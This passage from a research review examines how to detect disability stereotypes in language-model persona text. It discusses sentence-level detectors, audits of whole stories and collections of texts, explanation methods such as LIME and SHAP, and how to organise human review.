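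The repaired average would still mix how many sentences look like stereotypes with how sure the detector is. An answer gets 34 points if the detector labels every sentence neutral with a score of 0.66. It also gets 34 points if the detector labels 30% of the sentences stereotypes and the rest neutral, all with a score of 0.9. A designer would want to treat these answers very differently. Calibrating the scores on persona text would at least make the repaired average an estimate of the share of stereotyping sentences.

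The detector's false Down syndrome flags could account for the whole difference, because a system that mentions the condition slightly more often may score higher without stereotyping more. GPT-4o's answers were also often one sentence longer than Persona-L's, despite a prompt asking for the same length. Averaging removes the effect of length alone, but not the effect of the extra sentence's content. To test whether one system stereotypes more than the other, people could label a random sample of answers from both without knowing which system wrote them.

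### Counting associations across stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, examines whole stories instead of single sentences. Twenty-three recent models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The models chose everything else. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's profile on 19 dimensions, including gender, education and profession.

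The researchers looked for attributes that occur together unusually often. They measured this with lift, the share of characters in one group who have an attribute divided by the share of all characters who have it. If 30% of Jewish characters worked in finance and 10% of all characters did, the lift would be 3. They kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. This left 1,580 associations, which 247 people in the UK rated for harm.

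Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. An association between poverty and disability recurred in all ten languages. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Forbidding stereotypical depictions in the prompt tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

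No sentence-level detector could find most of these patterns, because a story about one Jewish banker contains nothing to flag. But a count of 45 associations doesn't show how often a reader would meet a stereotype. The count also depends on the study's design and raters. More stories would make weaker associations statistically significant, and an attribute that more than half of all characters share can never reach a lift of 2. Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because a British panel may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere.

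The 19 dimensions are demographic, so this audit would also miss the cheerful persona with Down syndrome. An auditor could add mood to the profile, generate the same personas with and without Down syndrome, and compare how often each group is cheerful. Reporting both percentages, as well as whether the lift exceeds 2, would show how strong the pattern is even if most of the other personas are also cheerful.

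## What sentence-level detection misses in text about disability

A persona can contain a stereotype even when none of its sentences does. Suppose a language model writes this about Anna, who is 28 and has Down syndrome:

1. Anna starts every shift at the bakery by hugging her colleagues.
2. When a customer complained about his bread, she smiled and gave him a cookie.
3. Her mother chose the bakery because it is close to home.
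4. Her brother looks after her bank account.
5. At bedtime she said it had been the best day ever.

A detector that reads one sentence at a time should flag none of the five, because each describes something that could be true of a real adult. Together, they describe a woman who is happy whatever happens and decides nothing for herself.

Combining the sentence scores doesn't solve this. If a detector gives each of the persona's five sentences a 10% chance of being a stereotype, the average is also 10%. If the five chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one sentence is a stereotype (1 − 0.9⁵), but five unrelated facts about a bakery with the same scores would also get 41%. The scores don't record what each sentence says about Anna, so no sum or average of them can show that the sentences all portray her the same way.

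### What caregivers and specialists noticed

Wu and colleagues, the Persona-L team, interviewed four parents, three siblings or step-siblings, a life skills teacher, an occupational therapist and a special education assistant. All ten had supported people with Down syndrome, for periods ranging from just over a year to 37 years. In sessions of 60 to 80 minutes, each participant created three personas, one each for family, education and employment, and chatted with one of them about routines, communication and support. They then rated the persona, discussed it, and marked stereotypes, first on their own and then with the detector's flags visible.

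Participants accepted much of the content. The occupational therapist recognised the visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups the personas mentioned, and the special education assistant found a reference to Taylor Swift realistic. Participants objected more to the delivery. One complained that "everything has an exclamation point", and the teacher noticed that every answer consisted of a reply, a reason and a question back. Others said the personas kept returning to music, dancing and family support, and never mentioned a struggle.

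They also criticised the form designers fill in to create a persona, which had a maximum age of 40 and a fixed list of jobs. The table sorts the main objections by the input a detector would need to identify them.

| Objection | What a detector would need |
|---|---|
| Some lines sound childish or gushing | The sentence |
| A 12-year-old talks like someone applying for a job | The sentence and the persona's age |
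| Nothing ever goes wrong or makes the persona sad | All the answers |
| Every answer has the same structure | All the answers |
| The same few interests keep coming up | All the answers |
| The form has no ages above 40 | The form |
| The list of jobs is too ambitious or too narrow | The form |

More training data, such as gushing sentences about people with Down syndrome labelled as stereotypes, might help with the first objection. But people with Down syndrome are sometimes happy, so a classifier that flagged every happy sentence about them would be useless. Whether the happiness is a stereotype depends on whether the persona ever feels anything else.

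The objection about speech is harder to turn into a rule. The teacher said the personas' language was "at least three standard deviations higher" than realistic speech, and that many people with Down syndrome lack the breath control for long sentences. But participants also said it is a common stereotype that limited speech means limited thought. The occupational therapist had worked with students who spoke in one or two words and others who were far more verbal. If developers made every persona speak in short, simple phrases, they would replace one uniform portrayal with another. A better target would be personas that vary as much as real people do, and checking for that requires reading more than one persona.

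Persona-L's age limit came from its source material, which covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants took the limit as a sign that people with Down syndrome die young. A text detector can't catch this problem because it only checks what the tool writes, and the tool never writes about a 55-year-old. Someone who knows people with Down syndrome could quickly notice the missing ages by reading the tool's menus.

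### Whose objections these are

No person with Down syndrome took part in the interviews. Wu and colleagues defend interviewing caregivers by citing research in which parents reported reliably on their children's health and emotions in standard questionnaires. That is a reasonable argument for asking parents about a child's routines or moods, but a much weaker one for relying on them to judge whether a portrayal demeans an adult. One parent told the interviewers that when her adult son ordered a whiskey in a restaurant, the server asked the family whether it was okay. A study that asks only caregivers what counts as a stereotype similarly fails to ask people with Down syndrome themselves.

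The participants also disagreed, and some of their own views were limiting. One thought that waiting tables or customer service required someone "very high functioning", and another expected most people with Down syndrome not to have ordinary jobs. A third called it a stereotype that people with Down syndrome can only sweep floors or pour coffee. One participant said that teamwork was never a strength in any child with Down syndrome she had worked with. Another objected to the age limit, saying that people with Down syndrome can live into their forties and sometimes their fifties, while a parent mentioned photographs from seventieth birthdays.

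These disagreements would matter if developers used the participants' judgements as labels, because one participant would find a persona who waits tables unrealistic and another would see a welcome exception. Developers should ask people with Down syndrome whether they recognise themselves in the text.

Wu and colleagues don't report the participants' ratings of the personas or how many of the detector's flags the participants agreed with. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of fault that occur in persona text, but they can't show how common each kind is or what share of the faults the detector found.

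### How models and disabled people rate the same comment

Models can misjudge ableism even when it is visible in a single sentence. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and considered 175 of them ableist and 25 harmless. They had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States rate the comments for toxicity and ableism on ten-point scales. Four language models did the same. Three commercial toxicity classifiers rated only toxicity because they have no separate ableism score.

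| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

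The toxicity classifiers rated the ableist comments as far less toxic than the disabled raters did. The language models' ratings were much closer to the raters', especially when the question was about ableism. GPT-4's average rose by about a point and a half when the question changed from toxicity to ableism, while the disabled raters' average barely changed. The raters considered ableist comments toxic even when they were friendly. They gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. A developer who wants a model to find flattering stereotypes should therefore ask about them explicitly.

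Average scores can also make a model look worse than it is. Gemini gave ableist comments the lowest toxicity scores of the four language models, but its scores had the highest correlation with those of the disabled raters (0.51, against 0.36 for GPT-4). Uniformly low scores are easier to correct than scores that rank the comments wrongly, because developers can lower the threshold for a flag. Still, 0.51 is a moderate correlation, and part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Phutane and colleagues gave the human raters definitions of toxicity and ableism but deliberately gave the models none.

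The models' explanations suggest that they gave some correct ratings for poor reasons. Another 40 disabled people reviewed a sample of these explanations and found many generic. One comment was that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that this showed a misunderstanding of disability. A disabled participant explained that the comment was wrong because many blind people have some vision. Claude's explanation would fit almost any ignorant remark about disability, so it is little evidence that the model had identified what was wrong with this one.

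One of the harmless comments warned readers that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment an ableism score of 1.33, while Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. The two models' scores seem to reflect the presence of the slur more than what the writer said about it.

### Models that had the context and didn't use it

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, found the same weakness in four small open models: Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They used the models to label 2,121 sentences from AUTALIC, the collection of real conversations about autism, as ableist towards autistic people or not, and supplied the surrounding text with each sentence. For comparison, they used 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students had agreed. Six of the paper's authors also examined 100 of the models' labels and explanations in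 detail.

The models almost always labelled a sentence with an explicit slur as ableist, even if the writer was quoting someone else in order to disagree. They often did the same with "aspie" and "autie", which some autistic people use for themselves. But they tended not to flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after being given 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic. Neither the examples nor a prompt telling a model that it was an annotator who was very accepting of autistic people substantially improved agreement with the human labels.

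These results show that giving a model the context isn't enough if it bases its answer on a few words. A classifier that made the equivalent mistake on persona text would flag "People assume that Anna can't manage money, and they're wrong" and pass "Her brother looks after her bank account".

The prompt put the models at a disadvantage by asking for a label and an explanation of under five words, which left almost no room to work out who was speaking and why. The models were also small even for their time. Rizvi and colleagues mostly show agreement in charts and illustrate the reliance on keywords with examples, so it is unclear how often each mistake occurred. Their study is good evidence that this failure is worth testing for, but it does not reliably indicate how a larger model would perform.

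### The same praise in two countries

Sometimes the missing context is who is speaking, and to whom. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, took 100 of the comments from the earlier dataset and had 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rate them from 0 to 10. The two groups' average ableism scores for the ableist comments were close, at 6.47 and 6.97. They differed greatly on individual comments:

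| Comment | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| A message telling someone with ADHD that they are a superhero | 6.89 | 2.40 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

American participants heard condescension in the first two comments, while many Indian participants heard sincere encouragement. The Americans thought the third was a rude question anyone might face, disabled or not. The Indian participants thought of a disabled person who already worried that a partner had stayed out of pity. Both readings make sense, and we can't tell from the comment alone which is right. Only a few people rated each comment, so the exact scores are uncertain, but differences of four points or more are unlikely to be noise alone.

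The researchers also tested four Indian models (Airavata, Gajendra, Krutrim and Nanda) and four American ones (Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For the ableist comments, the American models' ableism scores averaged 8.56, well above the scores from both groups of people, and the Indian models' averaged 6.10. For a remark that attending a disability charity had been "very motivating", the American models' score (6.18) was close to the American participants' (5.78) and far above the Indian participants' (2.8). Mentioning India in the prompt did not significantly change most models' scores.

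Gajendra was worse than the Indian participants at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. Its average of 6.98 for the harmful comments almost matched theirs, but a model can do that easily by giving everything a middling score. It gave the harmless comments 3.91, compared with their 2.43.

Ratings of casual and formal Hindi versions of each comment also hint at how much the relationship matters. Indian participants rated the casual versions as slightly less toxic, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Some explained that casual wording sounded like a friend. Llama and Claude instead rated the casual wording as more toxic.

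A persona tool has one advantage over a social media filter because it usually has information about who is speaking. "You're always so positive!" could come from Anna's best friend or from a stranger on the bus. This advantage is lost if the detector receives only the sentence.

### Measuring cheerfulness across many texts

If a stereotype lies in what a model writes repeatedly, researchers can compare whole collections of text. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a disabled person and write a social media post. Each prompt named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or just "a disability", and asked for one of six kinds of post, such as an account of the day's activities. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 360 posts per model, or 1,080 in all. The researchers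 also generated 1,080 posts written as "a person", with no disability mentioned, and collected 1,250 posts by disabled people on Reddit.

A tool that counts positive and negative words rated between 96.4% and 99.7% of the posts by imaginary disabled people as positive, depending on the model. It rated 53.1% of the Reddit posts as negative. A classifier trained to spot signs of depression found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, including those the model wrote in the role of a person with depression.

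The Reddit posts are an imperfect comparison. People often turn to a support forum because something is wrong, and 204 of the posts came from a forum about depression. But even if all 204 were negative, about 44% of the remaining posts (459 of 1,046) would still be negative. At most 3.6% of any model's posts were negative, so the choice of forums can't explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison would use posts in which disabled people introduce themselves, since that is what the models had to write.

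The posts for "a person" were also almost all positive, and all three models used more words linked to sadness and fewer linked to joy when the imaginary writer was disabled. The models were therefore too cheerful compared with real disabled people, but no more cheerful than usual for them. The cheerfulness is still harmful, because it confirms the familiar stereotype of Down syndrome whatever the reason for it. To fix it, a developer would have to correct the model's general tone rather than something it has learned about disability.

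To compare the subject matter of the two collections, the researchers calculated a z-score for each word by dividing the difference between its log odds in the two collections by the standard error of that difference. This keeps rare words from ranking highly because of a few chance occurrences. The researchers treated words with a score above 1.96 as typical of one collection.

When writing posts as disabled people, the models used "inclusion", "journey" and "proud" more than the Reddit posts did, and "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" less. The two highest-scoring words for the models were "share" and "community", but the models may have repeated these from the prompts, which asked for posts "sharing" things or asking "the community" a question. With thousands of words compared, some that scored just above 1.96, the threshold for significance, will have done so by chance.

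The comparison with "a person" avoids most of the problem with the prompts, because five of the six kinds of post were the same. Words such as "career", "profession", "festival" and "sunset" were more typical of the people without a disability, while "advocate", "struggle" and "strength" were more typical of disabled people. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models leave work and leisure out of disabled people's lives. The evidence on work is rather thin, because the strongest word in the "work and career" group, one of the topics GPT-4o mini sorted the words into, is "wait". But "job" was one of the words most typical of the real posts, which also supports the conclusion.

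### What a test of whole texts would compare

A quick way to test a single persona is to reread it without the diagnosis. If Anna were described only as a 28-year-old baker, most readers would wonder why her mother had chosen her job and her brother ran her bank account. A text may include a good reason for this, but the persona above doesn't.

A document-level detector could do something similar by answering fixed questions about the whole text:

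- Does the main character ever feel sad, angry or bored?
- Who makes the decisions about work, money and free time?
- Does she ever refuse something or disagree with anyone?
- Does any difficulty remain unsolved?

Anna's persona would get a "no" on the first, third and fourth questions, and someone else makes the only decision about work or money. That doesn't prove the text is a stereotype, because a short account of one happy day could get the same answers. The tool should therefore report what it found, such as "Anna makes no decisions in this text", and let the designer judge. Developers could in principle fine-tune an encoder to do this, since a short persona fits within the 512 tokens BERT can read at once. The obstacle is training data, because they would need hundreds of personas that people had labelled as whole texts.

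A corpus-level test asks the same questions of many personas. Comparing otherwise identical personas with and without Down syndrome, as an auditor might do for mood, also works for independence. Suppose a tool writes 200 of each, with the same ages, jobs and themes, and people or a language model record the answers. The figures are invented:

| Feature | With Down syndrome | Without | Difference, with 95% margin |
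|---|---|---|---|
| No sadness, anger or boredom | 176 (88%) | 164 (82%) | 6 points ± 7 |
| No decision by the main character | 90 (45%) | 16 (8%) | 37 points ± 8 |

The difference in mood could be due to chance. Like the models that Bombieri and colleagues tested, this tool portrays nearly everyone as cheerful. The difference in decisions is far too large to be due to chance, and no sentence-level flag rate would have shown it.

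Equal percentages shouldn't automatically be the goal, because many adults with Down syndrome do get help with money, and output that left this out would also be misleading. Comparing the output with that for other personas shows whether the tool treats the group differently. To check whether the portrayal is realistic, the auditor also needs to compare it with accounts people with Down syndrome have written of their own lives. If 20% of those accounts contained no decision by the writer, a figure of 45% in the tool's output would be too high and 8% too low.

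### Whether newer models solve the problem

The language models in these studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones probably read context better. A current model can take in a whole persona, its profile and the conversation around it, and it probably misreads quoted slurs less often than a model with 7 billion weights did.

Direct evidence is harder to find. The two studies of ableist comments used many of the same comments, and the second used newer versions of three of the four American models. The table shows the gap between each rater's average ableism scores for ableist and harmless comments. A larger gap means the rater distinguished more clearly between the two.

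| Rater | Phutane and colleagues | Phutane and Vashistha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemini Flash, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 in both | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Disabled people in the United States | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All four models made a much clearer distinction in the second study. Llama 3.1 improved almost as much as the others, even though both studies used the same generation of Llama. Most of the change may therefore come from other differences between the studies, such as the selection of comments, a scale that started at 0 instead of 1, or the size of the Llama model. The comments are also mostly single remarks, so a better score on them wouldn't show that a model can follow a pattern through a longer text.

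In 2026, Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse whole stories as well as single sentences. They used only stories in which disabled readers had already found ableism, so their study can't show how often the model would flag a harmless story as ableist.

Developers can test a current model with pairs of personas that differ in a few places. In a second version of Anna's persona, she could choose the bakery herself, argue with the customer about his bread and go to bed in a bad mood, while her brother still looks after her bank account. A model that assesses the text as a whole should flag the first version but not the second. If it flags both because of the bank account, or neither because every sentence is polite, it is still assessing one sentence at a time.

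## Explaining flags and organising human review

People still have to check what even a good detector flags, and it is easy to underestimate how much checking this takes. Suppose a persona tool has generated 10,000 sentences, of which 500 (5%) contain a stereotype. A detector with 82% recall and 82% specificity catches 410 of them and misses 90. It also wrongly flags 18% of the 9,500 harmless sentences, or 1,710. Reviewers therefore have 2,120 flagged sentences to check, of which only 19% contain a stereotype.

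The detector is still useful, because a reviewer would find 410 stereotypes in the 2,120 flagged sentences, compared with about 106 in the same number of sentences chosen at random. But a designer checking one persona of 20 sentences would typically see about four flags, three of them wrong.

### Reading time against misses

Developers can reduce false flags by raising the score a sentence needs to be flagged, but the detector will then miss more stereotypes. The table is based on the assumptions that the scores of stereotypes and harmless sentences form two bell curves of equal width, and that a reviewer needs 20 seconds per sentence.

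| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Sentences to read | Reading time | Stereotypes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66% | 92% | 1,090 | 6 hours | 170 |
| Middle | 82% | 82% | 2,120 | 12 hours | 90 |
| Low | 92% | 66% | 3,690 | 21 hours | 40 |
| No detector | – | – | 10,000 | 56 hours | 0 |

With each step down the table, reviewers must read more sentences to find one more stereotype. They read 13 for each additional stereotype when moving from the high threshold to the middle one, 31 at the next step, and 158 when going on to read everything. A high threshold suits a designer who wants a few reliable hints, while a team checking a tool before release can take on the extra reading that a lower one requires.

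Reviewers who read only the flagged sentences can work out the detector's precision but learn nothing about the 90 stereotypes it missed. They therefore also need a random sample of the 7,880 unflagged sentences. If they found three stereotypes in a sample of 300, the Wilson interval would run from 27 to 228 misses, which gives a recall between 64% and 94%. A sample of 1,000 with 11 stereotypes would narrow the recall range to between 73% and 90%.

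The sample also matters for retraining. If developers add only the reviewed flags to the training data, every correction will be of a false positive. The added data will include none of the stereotypes the detector missed, so retraining may make it miss more of them.

### Highlighting the words behind a flag

A tool can show a reviewer the flagged sentence alone, the surrounding text, a label, a score, the words that raised the score, or a written explanation. The score is informative only if someone has calibrated it. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for finding the words that raised the score. Both remove words from the sentence and measure how the score changes, so neither requires access to the classifier's internals.

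Take the phrase "always cheerful" and suppose a classifier gives these stereotype scores:

| Words left in | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "always" | 0.20 |
| "cheerful" | 0.40 |
| "always cheerful" | 0.90 |

SHAP measures how much a word adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the words could be put back. Adding "always" to nothing raises the score by 0.10, and adding it to "cheerful" raises it by 0.50, so its SHAP value is 0.30. "Cheerful" adds 0.30 or 0.70, an average of 0.50. The two values sum to 0.80, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. For a sentence of n words, the formula is

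φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and word j) − f(S)]

where f is the classifier's score, S is a set of words that doesn't include word j, and the sum runs over all such sets. With two words, both fractions are 1/2.

LIME fits a simple model to the scores, in which each word adds a fixed amount. It looks for the amounts β that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ πₖ [f(xₖ) − (β₀ + β₁xₖ₁ + … + βₙxₖₙ)]²

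Each k is one shortened version of the sentence, and xₖⱼ is 1 if word j is still in it and 0 if not. The weight πₖ is larger for versions that are closer to the original. If the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty version 0.25, LIME gives "always" 0.37 and "cheerful" 0.57. These are higher than the SHAP values because each word has more effect when the other is present, and LIME gives more weight to versions that include the other word. A sentence of 20 words has over a million shortened versions, so software usually tries only some of them, and LIME's results can change from one run to the next.

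King and colleagues tested LIME on 5,060 sentences in which they knew which word made the sentence stereotyped or neutral, because that word had filled the gap in the original benchmark item. LIME usually identified this word, giving it the highest weight in 64.4% of cases. A random guess in a ten-word sentence would be right 10% of the time.

King and colleagues also compared LIME's weights with SHAP's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both methods divide the importance among the words in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.711 when LIME's top word matched the known one and 0.553 when it didn't. They suggest using this agreement as a confidence score for the explanation.

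The agreement score is a poor guide to whether a flag is right, since its correlation with correct classification was only 0.18. The published examples also suggest that the score is unstable. Three wrongly flagged LLaMA sentences about a Laotian immigrant arriving "on a visa" differ only in capital letters, but they scored 0.46, 0.42 and 0.76. The highest of these scores exceeds the 0.69 for Claude 2's "on a boat" sentence, where the flag is much easier to defend.

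LIME's explanation may be accurate even when it doesn't match the known word. If a classifier has learned to flag every mention of Down syndrome, an accurate explanation should highlight the name of the condition, even though no human reader would. Finding such shortcuts may be the best use of highlighting. A reviewer who sees "Down syndrome" highlighted in repeated false flags has probably found one, and the developers can confirm it with matched sentences.

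In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared the words highlighted by explanation methods with those highlighted by people. They trained a BERT classifier on gender stereotypes and had three crowdworkers highlight the words that indicated a stereotype in each text it had correctly flagged. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words highlighted by both by the number highlighted by either. If a person highlights "always cheerful" and SHAP highlights those two words plus "Down syndrome", the overlap is two words out of four, or 50%.

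SHAP scored 38% and LIME 32% when the words they highlighted were compared with the words that at least two crowdworkers had chosen. Two methods that use the classifier's internals did no better than SHAP, and the best combination of methods also scored only 38%. On hate speech, SHAP scored 65%, probably because slurs and threats are easier to pick out.

The overlap is low partly because people highlight fewer words than the software does. People also disagreed with each other: all three chose a word in common in only 540 of 1,371 texts, and it was mostly one like "woman" or "men", which names the group without showing what the text claims about it. Jeyaraj and Delany tested only correct flags, so their results don't show what the methods highlight in false ones, which make up four-fifths of the flags reviewers receive in the example above.

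### Explanations written after the decision

GPT-4 has no part in Persona-L's decision to flag a sentence, although Wu and colleagues describe its explanations in the tooltips as transparent reasoning. After the encoders choose a stereotype, the system prompts GPT-4 to point out how the sentence reflects it. GPT-4 can write a sensible account of what might be wrong with the sentence, but it has no information about which words or training examples led the encoders to flag it.

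False flags are a particular problem because GPT-4 is asked to explain a stereotype even when there isn't one. If the encoders flag "Anna's support worker helps her to plan her bus journey", GPT-4 might write that the sentence portrays people with Down syndrome as dependent. This sounds plausible, and a designer would have no way to tell it from an explanation of a correct flag. When the encoders wrongly call a sentence neutral, the system generates a message that it detected no stereotypes, which gives false reassurance.

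Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested what happens when a model's explanation supports a wrong label. They had GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it wasn't, whatever the original label. The study had 2,400 participants in the United States, and three of them rated each combination of tweet and explanation from 1 to 5.

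| Explanation shown | Hatefulness of harmless tweets | Hatefulness of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation moved the ratings of harmless tweets by almost half a point in either direction. Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets, but that figure is less convincing because it counts tweets whose majority label changed between two groups of three raters, and some labels would have changed without any explanation. Even when raters saw explanations for both sides, many labels changed although the average ratings hardly moved.

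People changed the fewest labels when they saw step-by-step arguments for both sides. These averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll far enough to read them in full. GPT-3 is also an old model, and a current one might refuse to defend a label that is plainly wrong. If it does defend the label, its argument will probably be more persuasive than GPT-3's.

A suggested label can influence people even without an argument for it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels without seeing them as suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could see them. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster.

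Some of this shift may be improvement, since the workers had 20 labels to remember and a suggestion could remind them of one they had overlooked. Either way, it seriously affects testing. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tested Persona-L's detector on labels from designers who had seen its flags could get a similarly inflated score.

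Some evidence supports showing explanations to reviewers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), professional moderators took 1.34 seconds less per post, with no loss of accuracy, when the system showed which part of a post was harmful and why. Over 2,120 flags, that would save about 47 minutes out of 12 hours. Generic explanations were less useful, as 80% of moderators looked at them only when in doubt and 12% ignored them.

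None of these experiments used a stereotype detector, and experienced moderators may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. Developers of a persona tool could measure the effect by taking 400 flags that reviewers have found to be wrong and showing them to new reviewers, half with an explanation and half without. If people accepted 45% of the explained flags and 30% of the others, the difference would be 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

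Until someone has run such a test, reviewers should judge each sentence before they see the flag, as the caregivers in the Persona-L study did. The tool can then show the highlighted words and, if it uses a language model, one sentence for the flag and one against it.

### Who should judge

Smith and colleagues recruited 110 disabled people to look for ableism in seven short stories by GPT-4o, each about a character with a different kind of disability. Between 15 and 18 people with that disability read each story and rated every sentence on a five-point scale. All had a degree and some training related to diversity or disability, and all broadly accepted the study's definitions of ableism. They still disagreed a great deal:

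| Survey group | Fleiss' kappa | Ordinal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual or learning disability | 0.396 | 0.535 |
| Neurodiversity | 0.327 | 0.471 |
| Deafness | 0.309 | 0.444 |
| Blindness | 0.303 | 0.376 |
| Mental health | 0.292 | 0.458 |
| Autism | 0.180 | 0.463 |
| Reduced mobility | 0.175 | 0.246 |

Fleiss' kappa treats "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, no matter how close they are, which may explain why some values are so low. The ordinal measure accounts for the order of the answers and is more than twice as high on the autism story. Even so, agreement is far below the 0.775 for Persona-L's seed sentences, which came from lists of familiar myths. Members of the group don't all view a subtle sentence the same way, so a single disabled reviewer can't settle what counts as a stereotype.

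In a second study, Smith and colleagues condensed these annotations into one "human" annotation per story and compared it with one by GPT-4o. New disabled participants, who at first believed that both came from an AI, agreed with 72.3% of the judgements in each. Overall, 47 participants (43.9%) preferred GPT-4o as an annotator, 25 (23.4%) preferred the human version and 35 (32.7%) had no preference, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

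The human version was a composite, however. It included any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason, and when people disagreed, the researchers added material instead of removing it. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the participants' explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited these line by line to restore the participants' wording. Participants criticised the result for being wordy and for corrections that didn't match the explanations. One would expect these flaws in a text assembled from many people's answers, and they don't show that any single disabled annotator writes that way.

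GPT-4o had other advantages. The human annotators had to keep each sentence-level explanation under 300 characters and avoid personal examples, while the researchers tried several prompts for GPT-4o before choosing one that gave coherent results. However, GPT-4o's drafts may have made the human version more polished, which would have narrowed the gap. The comparison therefore supports using a language model to write clear explanations, but it is weak evidence that the model's judgement is as good as disabled people's.

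The equal agreement also shows little about what an annotator missed, because participants rated the phrases it had marked. They also read the explanation before giving their opinion. One participant "didn't think this story was ableist at all" until the AI's notes suggested otherwise. The participant may have learned something from the notes, or may have been persuaded in the way that Wang and colleagues measured.

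In six of the seven surveys, participants rated the human version higher for finding ableist phrases, and in six they rated GPT-4o higher for correcting them. The differences are small, but they suggest a reasonable division of work in which people decide what is wrong and a language model drafts alternatives. Participants had reservations about the rewording, and one complained that removing a character's deafness had made the portrayal less nuanced. The writer should therefore be able to choose among several versions or keep the original.

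The degree requirement also means the group with intellectual or learning disabilities probably included few, if any, people with Down syndrome. Persona-L's developers can't assume the group's answers would match those of people with Down syndrome. They should recruit people with Down syndrome directly, and use caregivers as additional reviewers, storing the caregivers' answers separately.

### Majority labels or the spread of opinion

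A majority label doesn't show how divided the readers were. A third of participants called the blind character's "sense of accomplishment" ableist, but its majority label would have been "not ableist", the same as for a sentence nobody objected to. A designer would probably want to know that some readers objected.

With few readers, the majority view also depends partly on luck. Suppose 60% of the relevant people would see a stereotype in a sentence. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would see none 35% of the time, and a majority of seven would see none 29% of the time. If 95% of people would see the stereotype, three readers would get the wrong majority less than 1% of the time. Three readers are therefore enough for clear sentences, but no affordable number gives a stable yes or no when people are divided. Recording "three of five readers saw a stereotype" is more accurate than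 recording a yes or no.

An average rating can hide disagreement. On a five-point scale, two 1s and two 5s have the same mean as four 3s, even though the raters hold opposite views. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind of split and tests whether a model can predict disagreement from the text alone. The predictions were moderately accurate, and the study suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people. But the models often underestimated the strongest splits, so a review team should also send extra readers some items that the model expects people to agree on.

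Comparing two systems also requires more readers. Some people flag freely and others hardly ever, so one person's answers to 100 sentences are not independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item in a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for different sets of raters working on separate batches of items.

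Clearer instructions resolve some disagreements between reviewers. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, annotators had trouble distinguishing general ableist language from language aimed at autistic people. The team revised its definitions and added examples of subtle ableism, such as calling a disability "inspiring" or disabled people "innocent" or "pure". Reviewers should therefore note why they were unsure. Developers can then fix a rule that several reviewers found unclear, and should keep the disagreement in the data when reviewers understood the rule but still disagreed.

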